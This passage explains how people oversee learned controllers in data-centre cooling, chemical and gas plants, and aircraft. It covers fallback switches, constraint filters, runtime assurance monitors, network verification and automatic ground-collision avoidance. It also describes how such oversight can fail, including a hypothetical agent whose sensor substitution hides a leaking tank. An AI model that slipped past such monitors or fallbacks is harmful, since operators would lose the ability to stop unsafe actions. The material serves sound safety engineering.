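When an operator leaves AI control, conventional rules take over, so nobody has to run the pumps by hand. Unlike the Air France pilots, a data-centre operator who distrusts the program only has to decide to switch, without needing a diagnosis or practice with the equipment.

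Gamble and Gao, who worked on the system, do not report how often operators used the override or how often the failover operated. They also do not claim a mathematical proof that the handover always comes in time, a proof engineers have attempted for some aircraft.

### Savings under tighter limits

When direct control launched, cooling was 12 percent more efficient than before, and nine months later the improvement had reached about 30 percent. Efficiency is measured by the electricity needed per ton of cooling (the removal of about 3.5 kilowatts of heat), so a plant that went from 0.60 to 0.42 kilowatts per ton would have improved by 30 percent. These gains are relative to past performance, with no comparison group, so repairs or changes in the load may account for some of the improvement.

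These figures can't be compared exactly with the 40 percent from 2016 because they use a different measure. But part of the gap was deliberate, as Google restricted the program to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings to put safety and reliability first. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured. They attribute the improvement over the nine months to the growth in training examples from about 12 million to more than 80 million.

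### How the program chooses an action

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building management systems supplier Trane, describe such an algorithm much more fully in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They say their core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. They tested it on the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. These plants were harder to control than a data centre because the demand for cooling changes with the number of people in the building and the program had to coordinate several chillers.

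Every five minutes the program goes through these steps:

1. It reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. Engineers selected these from 176.
2. It generates up to 100,000 candidate actions. An action consists of 12 settings, including the temperature setpoint of each chiller and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run.
3. Ten neural networks predict what each candidate would lead to in the next 15 minutes. They predict its energy use and 24 other quantities that have limits, such as the highest water temperature.
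4. The program removes the candidates whose predicted results break a limit.
5. It usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.

The ten networks have the same structure, but they start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order. They tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and to disagree about rare ones, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. The filter in step 4 uses this spread as a safety margin. A candidate stays only if

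mean + α × standard deviation ≤ limit

where the mean and standard deviation come from the ten predictions, and engineers choose α. Suppose α is 2 and the temperature must not exceed 27 °C. For one candidate the networks predict 26.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.3. The total is 26.6, so the candidate passes. For another they predict 25.8 °C with a standard deviation of 0.9. This one has the lower average, but its total is 27.6, so the program rejects it.

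Luo and colleagues actually set α to 1. The second candidate would then total 26.7 and pass. A higher α is safer but removes more candidates, including some that would have saved energy without breaking any limit.

The program experiments in about 5 percent of decisions, or 14 a day, within the same limits as its other decisions. It picks at random from the candidates that passed the filter, favouring those that look promising but uncertain, and learns from the result.

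### When all ten networks are wrong

The margin only covers disagreement between the networks, and ten networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues found that their early networks often based their predictions on the current state of the plant alone, without using the proposed settings. The old rule-based controller had used many of the same settings throughout, so its records contained little evidence of what other settings would do. Ten networks with this fault could make nearly the same wrong prediction about a harmful action.

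The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the fault, because the networks were accurate as long as the settings stayed the same. The engineers found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what they expected. For example, their data showed that two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons but less at 800 tons. They tested the networks against a few dozen such relationships, and the average result became the main criterion for deploying a new model. They then gave each group of predictions its own selection of inputs and trained the networks only on data from the program's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

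Another team at Google also got worse results from a model trained on old records. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate controller for the fans and water valves on a server floor. The team trained one model on three hours of random adjustments and another on a week of records from the existing controllers. Cooling cost less with the first model in every combination of water temperature and server load they compared. The team kept the random adjustments within a range that past data showed to be safe, and limited how far a fan or valve could move in one step.

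This complicates the operator's job. The safest-looking data comes from a controller that rarely uses new settings, but a model trained on that data may not accurately predict what happens when someone changes them.

### Limits on settings and limits on results

Luo and colleagues had to respect 59 limits on actions and 24 on future conditions. A limit on an action might require that a chiller's setpoint be no higher than 42 °F (5.6 °C). The program can guarantee this because it only generates candidate actions that comply. A limit on future conditions might require that the water stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) for the next 15 minutes. The program can only predict whether the water will stay that cool, and the prediction may be wrong because the networks are wrong or the weather changes.

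The permitted range of valve openings on the water tank limits only actions, so a learned controller could keep every valve command in range and still break the maximum water level, which is a limit on future conditions. At the two test sites, the building management system had its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment.

Even a guaranteed limit covers only the command, not its effect. At one site, the temperature sensor in a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the water supply, so when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the main sensor measured the water at 43 °F. The program learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the water to the permitted 45 °F. An operator who saw only the setpoint could have thought the program was breaking the limit, even though the water was at the permitted temperature.

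Conversely, if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47 would produce water at 47 until the program adapted. Luo and colleagues report that technicians recalibrated sensors during the project and that the readings jumped as a result, but they don't report that this caused a violation.

### Trials on alternating days

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues let their program and Trane's rule-based controller run each plant on alternate days for about three months. Alternating gave both controllers similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. They discarded the first two hours after each switch, because the previous controller's actions were still affecting the plant. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

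The program used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. This is better evidence than Google's earlier before-and-after figures. The comparison was also fairly demanding, since engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers before the trials. But the trials covered only two sites and took place in the milder months between the warm and cool seasons. The program saved the most in cooler weather and at lower loads. When it was hot and the machines were running close to capacity, it had fewer options.

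Some of the savings came from a better division of work between cooling towers and chillers. Running the towers harder uses more electricity, but it gives the chillers colder water to transfer heat into, which can reduce total use. The rule-based controller kept this water at a fixed temperature, whereas the program adjusted the temperature to the conditions.

The savings at one site grew over the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that the program may have learned from more data, but they also fixed software during the trial, and the autumn weather may have helped. They could not test how much each part of the system contributed, because running each version would have taken too long.

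### Broken limits and corrections by hand

The program sometimes broke limits on future conditions, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Both controllers broke some of these limits because they were too tight, and the engineers worked with Trane to correct those limits. Luo and colleagues had decided from the start to tolerate small violations. They could not guarantee that there would be none, and they found it very hard to get people to put a price on each one.

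Other limits contradicted each other, so at times no candidate action satisfied them all, and the engineers had to work out which limits were in conflict. They also regularly compared the program's decisions with the old controller's. Several times the old controller had taken an action that the new limits prohibited, and the engineers relaxed those limits too.

The facility managers had never before had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, in mathematical form. They found this very hard, though they could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable. The limits for the chiller plant needed repeated correction, even though a chiller plant is a fairly confined system.

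The engineers also wrote rules to decide how many chillers to run, and left the other settings to the networks. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so turning one off requires knowing whether the others can cope for that long, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers did not let the program change the order in which chillers start, because changing it has effects over several weeks.

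The rule-based controller remained the default, and the program could take over only after an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the program broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either Google's team or Trane could also switch the program off if uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch by hand before the program could resume.

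### Overseeing limits and outcomes

Nobody can check ten networks' predictions for 100,000 candidate settings every five minutes, which fits Bainbridge's point that people cannot check such a computer's decisions in real time. Google's operators therefore oversee the limits and the outcomes. They do not have to know why the system chose a particular setting or find a better one.

By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, this can still be effective oversight. An operator who sees the temperature approaching a limit knows that returning to the rules should reduce the danger, whatever the cause. But the readings have to be right, and the rules have to be able to bring the plant back under control in the time left. A faulty sensor could mislead both the program and the operator, as it could at any plant, so the operator needs at least one reading that doesn't depend on the program's sensors.

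Alternating days also meant the fallback controller was used regularly, so everybody could see that it worked. At a site that runs on AI control for years, the fallback is not used regularly, and its rules may become outdated as engineers replace equipment. Operators may find this out only when they need the fallback.

Operators can also learn from outcomes without knowing the reasons. Gamble and Gao quote Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-centre operator, who was amazed that the program had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. He could understand the strategy once he had seen these results. But an unexpected setting that turns out badly could look much the same at first.

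### Reinforcement learning or predictive control

Many accounts, including the article in Data Centre Magazine, say Google's data-centre system uses reinforcement learning, but Gamble and Gao never use the term. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count the system as a confirmed case because he requires a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

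A predictive controller has a model of how the plant changes from one step to the next. It works out the best sequence of actions for the steps ahead, carries out the first and recalculates. Predictive control overlaps with reinforcement learning when the controller learns its model from data. Lazic and colleagues describe their server-floor controller as both predictive control and reinforcement learning, and *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) and Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) include it among reinforcement learning methods.

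Luo and colleagues say they prefer reinforcement learning because predictive control needs a detailed physical model of each building. But the server-floor controller used predictive control without such a model, so this need does not distinguish the two methods. The best evidence that the data-centre system used reinforcement learning is their remark that its algorithm is similar to their own. The remark comes from people at the same companies, but it falls short of the documentation Rawat asks for.

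The kind of model matters more to an operator than its label. Lazic and colleagues used a linear model, in which each sensor reading depends on nearby readings and machines through fixed coefficients, so an engineer can look up how strongly a fan affects nearby air pressure. With ten neural networks, the engineer has to run tests to find this out.

### Cooling systems since 2025

Researchers have published many new algorithms for data-centre cooling, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports one of the exceptions, a production data centre where a controller trained on existing records cut energy use by 14 to 21 percent.

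Some recent work tries to build physical knowledge into the controller. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) proposes training the controller under physical constraints so that it breaks fewer safety limits. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues that operators of very large computing sites would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser. It recommends models that cannot, for example, predict that more heat will require less cooling power. This rules out in advance some of the kinds of error that Luo and colleagues tested for after training.

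The newest commercial systems also act faster. In March 2026 the cooling-software company Phaidra (2026) announced a reinforcement learning agent for liquid-cooled AI data centres, where thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, a delay of three to five minutes. Phaidra's agent monitors the power the servers draw and changes the coolant setpoints in under 10 seconds. According to the company's press release, this reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 percent compared with well-tuned conventional controllers in tests at live sites.

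At that speed, an operator cannot review an action before it takes effect. The fallback may also become less reliable. Operators of these sites have been overcooling as a buffer against sudden heat, and Phaidra says its agent lets them raise the water temperature safely. But if they do and the agent fails during a surge, the conventional controller takes over with the same delay of several minutes and a smaller buffer.

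## Chemical plants run by reinforcement learning

Google's cooling program replaced control rules that already worked and could take over again at any time. In 2022, a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, used a learned controller for a task that operators had done manually because conventional automation had never managed it.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR, whose synthetic-rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April. One of the plant's distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Distillation separates liquids by their boiling points, and the substances in this column boil at similar temperatures, so small disturbances matter. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, says in its undated account *"A world's first" is now routine* that the operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady because fluctuations could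 spoil the product. They also wanted to minimize steam use by heating the column with waste heat from elsewhere.

Both goals depended on two valves. The plant had tried to automate them with ordinary control loops and with advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to give the loops their setpoints. Neither method could handle sudden changes in outdoor temperature caused by rain or snow, so the operators decided how far each valve should open and entered the values by hand, around the clock.

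The new controller used Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. The name refers to three techniques for learning from a limited number of trials. Dynamic policy programming keeps learning stable by changing the policy only gradually between training rounds. The kernel part estimates how good a situation is by comparing it with earlier ones. The factorial part breaks a large choice into smaller ones, so a controller for ten valves with five possible moves each can evaluate 50 separate moves instead of almost ten million combinations.

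Yokogawa first tried FKDPP on physical equipment in 2019, on a training rig with three connected water tanks. The algorithm had to control the level in the lowest tank while a device disturbed the flow at random.

### From the simulator to the plant

Yokogawa (2022) describes how the two companies prepared the controller for the distillation column. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data so that FKDPP could learn a policy where mistakes did no damage. The companies then checked the policy against past operating records, including how it behaved when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. At this stage, the operators still entered the suggested valve openings themselves, so a person saw each one before it took effect.

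Engineers waited until then to connect the controller to the plant's control system and let it move the valves. The existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in place, and the companies planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Operators could also switch the controller off.

The reinforcement learning system controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies report that the product met its specifications throughout and that operators had to do little more than monitor.

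The monitoring was less relaxed than this suggests. A member of the production team told Yokogawa that operators phoned him several times during the trial to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they hadn't thought of. They had a working off switch but apparently didn't know whether they should use it. A trial meant to show long, uninterrupted operation also gives people a reason not to use the switch. A rule that anyone may stop the controller without asking would have made the operators' power to stop it more secure.

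### Routine use and the evidence for it

After a maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for almost another year, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it operated stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the seasons, and that maintaining the liquid level took 40 percent less steam than under manual control. That figure does not cover the whole plant's steam use. According to Yokogawa's later account, the controller was still in routine use. It kept the level within 5 percent of the target, and the team hoped to narrow this to about 2 percent.

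The company's accounts differ on how well the controller worked after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement cites as a benefit that the same control model could remain in use after the maintenance shutdown, during which workers had modified the plant. The later account says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old version still worked and the engineers improved it anyway. But these accounts don't show how often such a controller would need retraining.

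All these results come from the companies that supplied and used the system. The two academic papers that Yokogawa cites for the algorithm tested it on a simulated vinyl acetate plant, so they are evidence for the method but not for the savings at Yokkaichi. The published comparison also lacks the safeguards of the trials by Luo and colleagues, who alternated controllers daily and matched the weather and load.

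The production team said it had no worries about safety because it could stop the AI and go back to normal operation. But the plant's control system had never been able to run these two valves automatically, so going back presumably means that operators set them by hand again. Unlike Google's rule-based fallback controller, the fallback at Yokkaichi depends on a manual skill, which fades with disuse, as Bainbridge warned.

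### Several agents at a gas plant

Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, has applied the same algorithm to a larger process. In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. The unit removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas by washing it with a solution of amines, chemicals that bind these gases. Steam then heats the solution to drive the gases off so the plant can reuse it. Using less solution and steam saves money, but too little of either leaves more acid gas in the product.

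Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator and checked them before connecting them to the plant. It introduced them in three phases, each adding sections of the unit, until they controlled its core process. The operators could see how the agents handled one section before the agents took over the next. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, the plant's existing safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact.

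The initial results were a 10 to 15 percent reduction in the use of amine and steam, about 5 percent less electricity, a steadier process and far less manual intervention. These too are the companies' own figures, and Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement gives no figures for gas purity, which would show whether the agents saved steam by operating closer to the limit. It also doesn't describe how the agents coordinate, which matters to an operator who wants to switch one off, because the others learned to work alongside it.

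Engineer Live says the agents can adapt to scenarios that their training did not explicitly include. Yokogawa defines the technology more cautiously, saying only that it can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". The interlocks are meant to handle the rest, but they respond only when a measurement crosses a fixed limit.

### An assistant beside the operator

FKDPP controls valves that operators used to adjust themselves, and it does so under their supervision. An AI can also advise operators or take over part of their supervisory work.

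| Position of the AI | Example | What the AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the operator | FKDPP at Yokkaichi and Fadhili | Moves valves | Watches the process and can switch the AI off |
| Beside the operator | Assistant at the Port Arthur refinery | Predicts alarms | Decides on a response and carries it out |
| In the operator's place | Honeywell's system for Borouge | Detects abnormal situations and can carry out approved responses | Supervises the responses and can pause them |

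In November 2025, Honeywell (2025), a US supplier of control systems, announced a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The assistant watches the delayed coking unit, which heats the heaviest oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. According to BIC Magazine, a trade publication, it correctly forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms. NCN Magazine's *Honeywell Unveils Commercial Launch of AI-Powered Control Room Assistant Following Successful Pilot* gives an average warning time of 5 to 10 minutes across all the pilots, including Chevron's.

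A few minutes' warning can help only if the correction takes effect within that time. The same is true of the grid alerts that Mussi and colleagues describe. The warning times are averages, so some warnings came later. Five correct forecasts are hard to judge without the number of false warnings and missed events.

An AI system that only gives advice keeps operators in practice, since they still make the adjustments. It also fails fairly safely. If it stops working, the ordinary alarms still sound, unless someone has removed some because the system seemed to make them unnecessary.

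### Honeywell's system for Borouge

Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition in June 2026, and it is meant to take over some of the operator's work (Honeywell, 2026). Colin Hams, a Honeywell manager, argues that operators need the most help with the abnormal situations that conventional automation leaves to them. In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), he says operators can supervise hundreds of variables in steady operation but can actively monitor only three to five items during a start-up or an abnormal event, when manual interventions can rise from a few an hour to hundreds.

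The system divides the work among several software agents. One looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted but still give readings within the normal range, so no alarm goes off. A second uses machine learning on historical data to find unusual patterns across connected parts of the process. A third applies fixed rules. The software normally runs at level 3 of the Purdue model, on separate hardware without an internet connection. Plants can update it without changing the control system below.

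The system can act without asking the operator at that moment, but only in ways that people have approved. For example, Control Global says it can automatically replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026) says that the first release can either guide operators through a response or carry out approved actions by itself. "Approved" has two meanings here. Hams says a plant's process experts verify every response in advance. His colleague Graeme Laycock, in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), describes changes that the user has OK'd, and says that users can pause the system and review what it wants to do. Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025) reports that in an earlier version, which Honeywell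 demonstrated in 2025, the assistant asked users to confirm their instructions.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an agent that waits for the operator's approval is at level 5, while one that carries out a response experts approved months earlier is at level 6 or above. A plant can apparently be set up either way. By default, the Experion environment has no access to the separate safety controller, so the agents should not be able to disable an interlock.

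Honeywell's announcement says that the system brings autonomous control rooms "into production", but its use at Borouge, a petrochemical company, has been more limited. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that by January 2026, after trials in 2025, Borouge had completed a proof of concept in live production at its Ruwais plant in Abu Dhabi. The results indicated the "potential" for up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs, but Borouge had not achieved these gains. In June, Borouge was still planning further demonstrations and assessing whether to extend the technology to more facilities. Honeywell planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026. Neither announcement lists the actions that the system took at Ruwais without an operator's approval.

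Honeywell Technologies has been more cautious with Forge Cognition, a separate product for buildings, which are usually less dangerous to run than petrochemical plants. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* that the product has an autonomous mode, but that the company's technology chief had not made it available and expected people to stay in the loop for perhaps another two to three years.

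### Who sets the limits

Operators of Google's data centres set limits on the cooling program and see the results. With Experion Cognition, much of this work moves to the experts who prepare the responses. A small language model converts the plant's written procedures into automated instructions. Where no procedure exists, the software prompts engineers to describe what they would do. Hams stresses that the model does not generate new responses while the plant is running, because AI can produce false answers.

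This prevents one kind of error, but the experts still have to foresee the situations in which a response would do harm. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers struggled to list in advance every unacceptable state of a chiller plant, which has far fewer such states than a petrochemical plant.

Even replacing a reading that seems faulty can go wrong. Suppose a simple agent supervises the water tank and calculates the level from the two flow meters. On the first day of the leak, the valve supplies 13 litres a second, the plant receives 12, and the level sensor correctly reads 3.00 metres. But according to the flow meters, the water should be rising by 36 centimetres an hour. After an hour, the agent could conclude that the sensor has frozen and replace 3.00 with 3.36. The control loop would then close the valve a little to bring the calculated level back to 3.00, and the real level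 would fall. If the leak stayed constant, the tank would be empty about seven hours later, while the screen still showed the level on target. The float switch would not help, because it responds only to high water.

Honeywell's agent may well use more measurements than this one. But a mismatch between a tank's level and its flows can mean either a bad sensor or a leak, and an expert who was thinking of bad sensors when approving the response may not have considered leaks. An operator who sees the original reading beside the calculated one can at least send somebody to look at the tank.

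### Slow drift and lost practice

A learned controller can hide a slow fault, as the loop on the leaking tank did. If a heat exchanger at Yokkaichi gradually fouled, FKDPP might keep the liquid within 5 percent of its target by using more steam each week. Operators who set the valves themselves might have noticed having to open them further. Once operators only watch the level, someone else has to track steam use over months, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

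Honeywell's agents could help because they look for deviations that alarms miss. But a program that learns what is normal from historical data can come to treat a slow decline as normal if engineers keep retraining it on recent records. Comparing the plant with a fixed reference, such as its performance just after maintenance, would avoid this.

People also need to check what the software filters out. At Nvidia's headquarters, where Honeywell tested Forge Cognition, the technology chief said that 90 to 95 percent of security alarms were false and that eight or nine people per shift had to clear them. The software now sorts the alarms, and operators can open each one and mark whether they agree. This is a good check while operators use it, but automation bias could lead them to use it less. Reviewing a random sample of alarms each week would take little time and would keep the check going.

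The loss of practice is harder to solve. Honeywell presents its system as a way to cope with the retirement of experienced operators. It says the agents will let less experienced people run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, and let each operator take responsibility for more of the plant. If this works, operators will be left with the problems for which nobody prepared a response, and they will have less experience and a larger area to watch. Bainbridge's concern about the next generation's skills also applies to the process experts who verify the responses.

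The Yokkaichi team is more hopeful. Its members said the AI sometimes moves the two valves in ways no person would think of, and that they can learn from watching it. Watching it could improve their understanding of the column, but not their skill at controlling it by hand. To get the practice Bainbridge recommended, they could use the simulator the AI was trained on, or work regular shifts in which the AI only suggests valve openings, as it did before the trial.

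## Aircraft systems that switch from a learned controller to a verified backup

Operators could switch off both Google's cooling program and the controller at Yokkaichi, but nobody had proved that the fallback would always take over in time. Aircraft engineers have tried to prove this for their own systems, because an aircraft can go from normal flight to an unavoidable crash within seconds. They accept that they may never be able to verify the learned controller, so they verify the equipment around it.

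### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It is the oldest form of runtime assurance, a wider term for systems that check a controller's commands during operation and replace the unsafe ones. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts. The primary controller performs the task and can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. The backup controller only has to keep the system safe, so it can be simple enough to verify. A monitor checks for commands or conditions that would lead the system to violate its safety limits, and a switch then gives control to the backup.

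The hard part is deciding when to switch. A car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. The monitor therefore has to check whether the system is still in the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, the condition is

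*v*² ≤ 2 × *a* × *d*

A car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. At 24 metres from the wall, it is already outside the recoverable set, although it won't hit the wall for another second or so.

A short proof shows that the arrangement keeps the system in the recoverable set if it starts there. Before each step, the monitor calculates where the primary controller's command would take the system. If the next state is also in the set, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over, and by definition it can keep the system in the set. In both cases the system is still recoverable at the next step, where the same argument applies.

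This proof uses no facts about the primary controller, so it holds for a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers can replace the network without repeating the proof. But the proof holds only if the model of how the system moves is accurate, the sensor readings are correct and the backup works.

### How much room a slow takeover costs

Suppose a learned controller runs the inlet valve of a tank that overflows at 10 metres. The water can rise by at most 0.05 metres a second. The backup closes the valve, which takes 20 seconds. The monitor checks the level every 5 seconds.

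In the worst case the water rises at full speed until the valve has closed. It rises by 1 metre in those 20 seconds, so the tank is recoverable up to 9 metres. But the level may also rise by 0.25 metres between two checks. The switch must therefore act by

10 − 0.05 × (20 + 5) = 8.75 metres

This is a cautious figure. If the inflow shrinks evenly while the valve closes, the water rises by only half a metre, and a limit of 9.25 metres would be low enough. But if the gauge can read 0.2 metres too low, the limit has to drop to 8.55 metres.

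Now suppose the monitor sounds an alarm instead, and an operator has to notice it, understand it and close the valve.

| Who closes the valve | Total delay | Highest safe level for the switch or alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The backup controller | 25 seconds | 8.75 metres |
| An operator who needs 1 minute | 85 seconds | 5.75 metres |
| An operator who needs 2 minutes | 145 seconds | 2.75 metres |
| An operator who needs 3 minutes | 205 seconds | None: even an empty tank could overflow |

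An operator who needs two minutes to respond can prevent an overflow only if the learned controller never uses more than about a quarter of the tank. A company that wants to use the rest has to install an automatic backup, slow the inflow or accept the risk.

### Finding the recoverable set

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Engineers can calculate the boundary beforehand, as with the tank, so that the monitor only has to make a quick comparison. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup at every step. It starts from the state that the primary controller's command would produce, and allows the command only if the simulated recovery stays within the limits and ends in a safe state, such as a car at rest or an aeroplane circling. Simulation is more practical for complicated systems and changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the recovery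 gets longer.

The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. If it returns control as soon as the state is safe again, the primary controller may steer the aircraft straight back to the safety boundary. Control can then flip rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out the equipment. The switch can avoid this by staying with the backup until the danger has passed or a person has investigated the problem. Other designs have no hard switch and adjust the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires.

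An aircraft can have a monitor and a backup at each control layer. In one design for drones, the lowest pair keeps the aircraft stable, the next checks the guidance commands, and others check the waypoints and task assignments.

A poor backup restricts the learned controller, because the recoverable set depends on what the backup can do. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several backup controllers and choose between them according to the circumstances, to restrict the primary controller as little as possible. They report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and also when its primary controller was a learned one trained to imitate examples.

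### ACAS Xu and the Reluplex verifier

Some researchers have tried to verify the neural network itself. Their usual test case is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells a drone how to avoid other aircraft.

ACAS Xu started out as a lookup table rather than a neural network. Its developers computed a score for each possible piece of advice, such as turning left or carrying on, in each situation. The system looks up its current situation and follows the advice with the best score. Such tables grow quickly as measurements are added. With five measurements, each divided into 40 steps, a table would need 40⁵ rows, or about 102 million.

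According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the ACAS Xu table was too large for existing aircraft computers, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. They split the table into parts and trained a small network for each, which made running a network about as fast as looking up the table. They also changed the training to improve the approximation where it was poor. In simulations, the networks performed as well as the table.

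This let the researchers compare the network's output with the right answer for every row, a check that most developers of learned controllers can't make. But the network also produces outputs for the infinitely many situations between the rows, which nobody can test one by one.

*Reluplex* (2017) presents a program that can check a neural network over a range of inputs. The user states a property the network should have, and the program searches the range for a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in the range.

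For example, suppose a tiny network sets a valve opening, in percent, from the water level *h*:

opening = 60 − 20 × max(0, *h* − 8)

The user wants to prove that the opening never exceeds 40 percent when the level is between 9 and 10 metres. The function max(0, *x*), known as a ReLU, has two cases. If *h* − 8 is negative, it returns 0 and the opening is 60 percent, but this cannot happen between 9 and 10 metres. In the other case the opening is 60 − 20 × (*h* − 8), which falls from 40 percent at 9 metres to 20 percent at 10. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds.

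The formula is linear within each case, so standard methods can solve it easily. But the number of cases can grow exponentially, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It temporarily allows mismatches between a ReLU's input and output, repairs them as it goes, and considers the two cases separately only if the repairs don't settle the question. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, and notes that this last step is often unnecessary.

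With this program, the researchers verified safety properties of the prototype ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than the networks earlier tools could analyse. A typical property would be that the network never advises staying on course when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

A proof of this kind applies to the numbers that enter the network. If a sensor reports an aircraft 500 metres to the left of its real position, the network may give advice that suits the reported position but not the real one. The proof also covers only the properties that somebody stated, and proving a property of a single piece of advice does not guarantee that a whole encounter ends safely. Applying the approach to large networks has been difficult, and a network that interprets camera images can have millions of weights.

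Someone also has to specify the conditions under which the network will operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method for this and applies it to a collision-avoidance system that also uses compressed tables. The resulting description was more detailed than others for the same use, which suggests the others had left some conditions vague.

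### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, told the student three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

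Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the primary controller and no component is learned. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path meets the terrain or a buffer above it, Auto GCAS takes control. On the F-16, its only recovery manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. Pilots already knew this manoeuvre from their training, which helped them trust the system.

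Hobbs and colleagues list the developers' requirements for the collision-avoidance system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They say this order, with collision prevention last, was critical to the system's acceptance.

The first requirement means that Auto GCAS must not start a recovery when the aircraft is too slow, when its angle of attack is too high, or during aerial refuelling. It also stays off if a subsystem it depends on has failed, whereas MCAS on the 737 MAX kept acting on a faulty sensor. Pilots can interrupt a recovery.

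To meet the second requirement, the developers had to define a needless intervention. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would scrape the ground. They decided that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds left is not needless, because a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted. An aircraft falling as fast as the student's loses about 1,350 feet in that time.

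This leaves little room for error, but intervening earlier risks false recoveries. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. For low flying, pilots can instead choose a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

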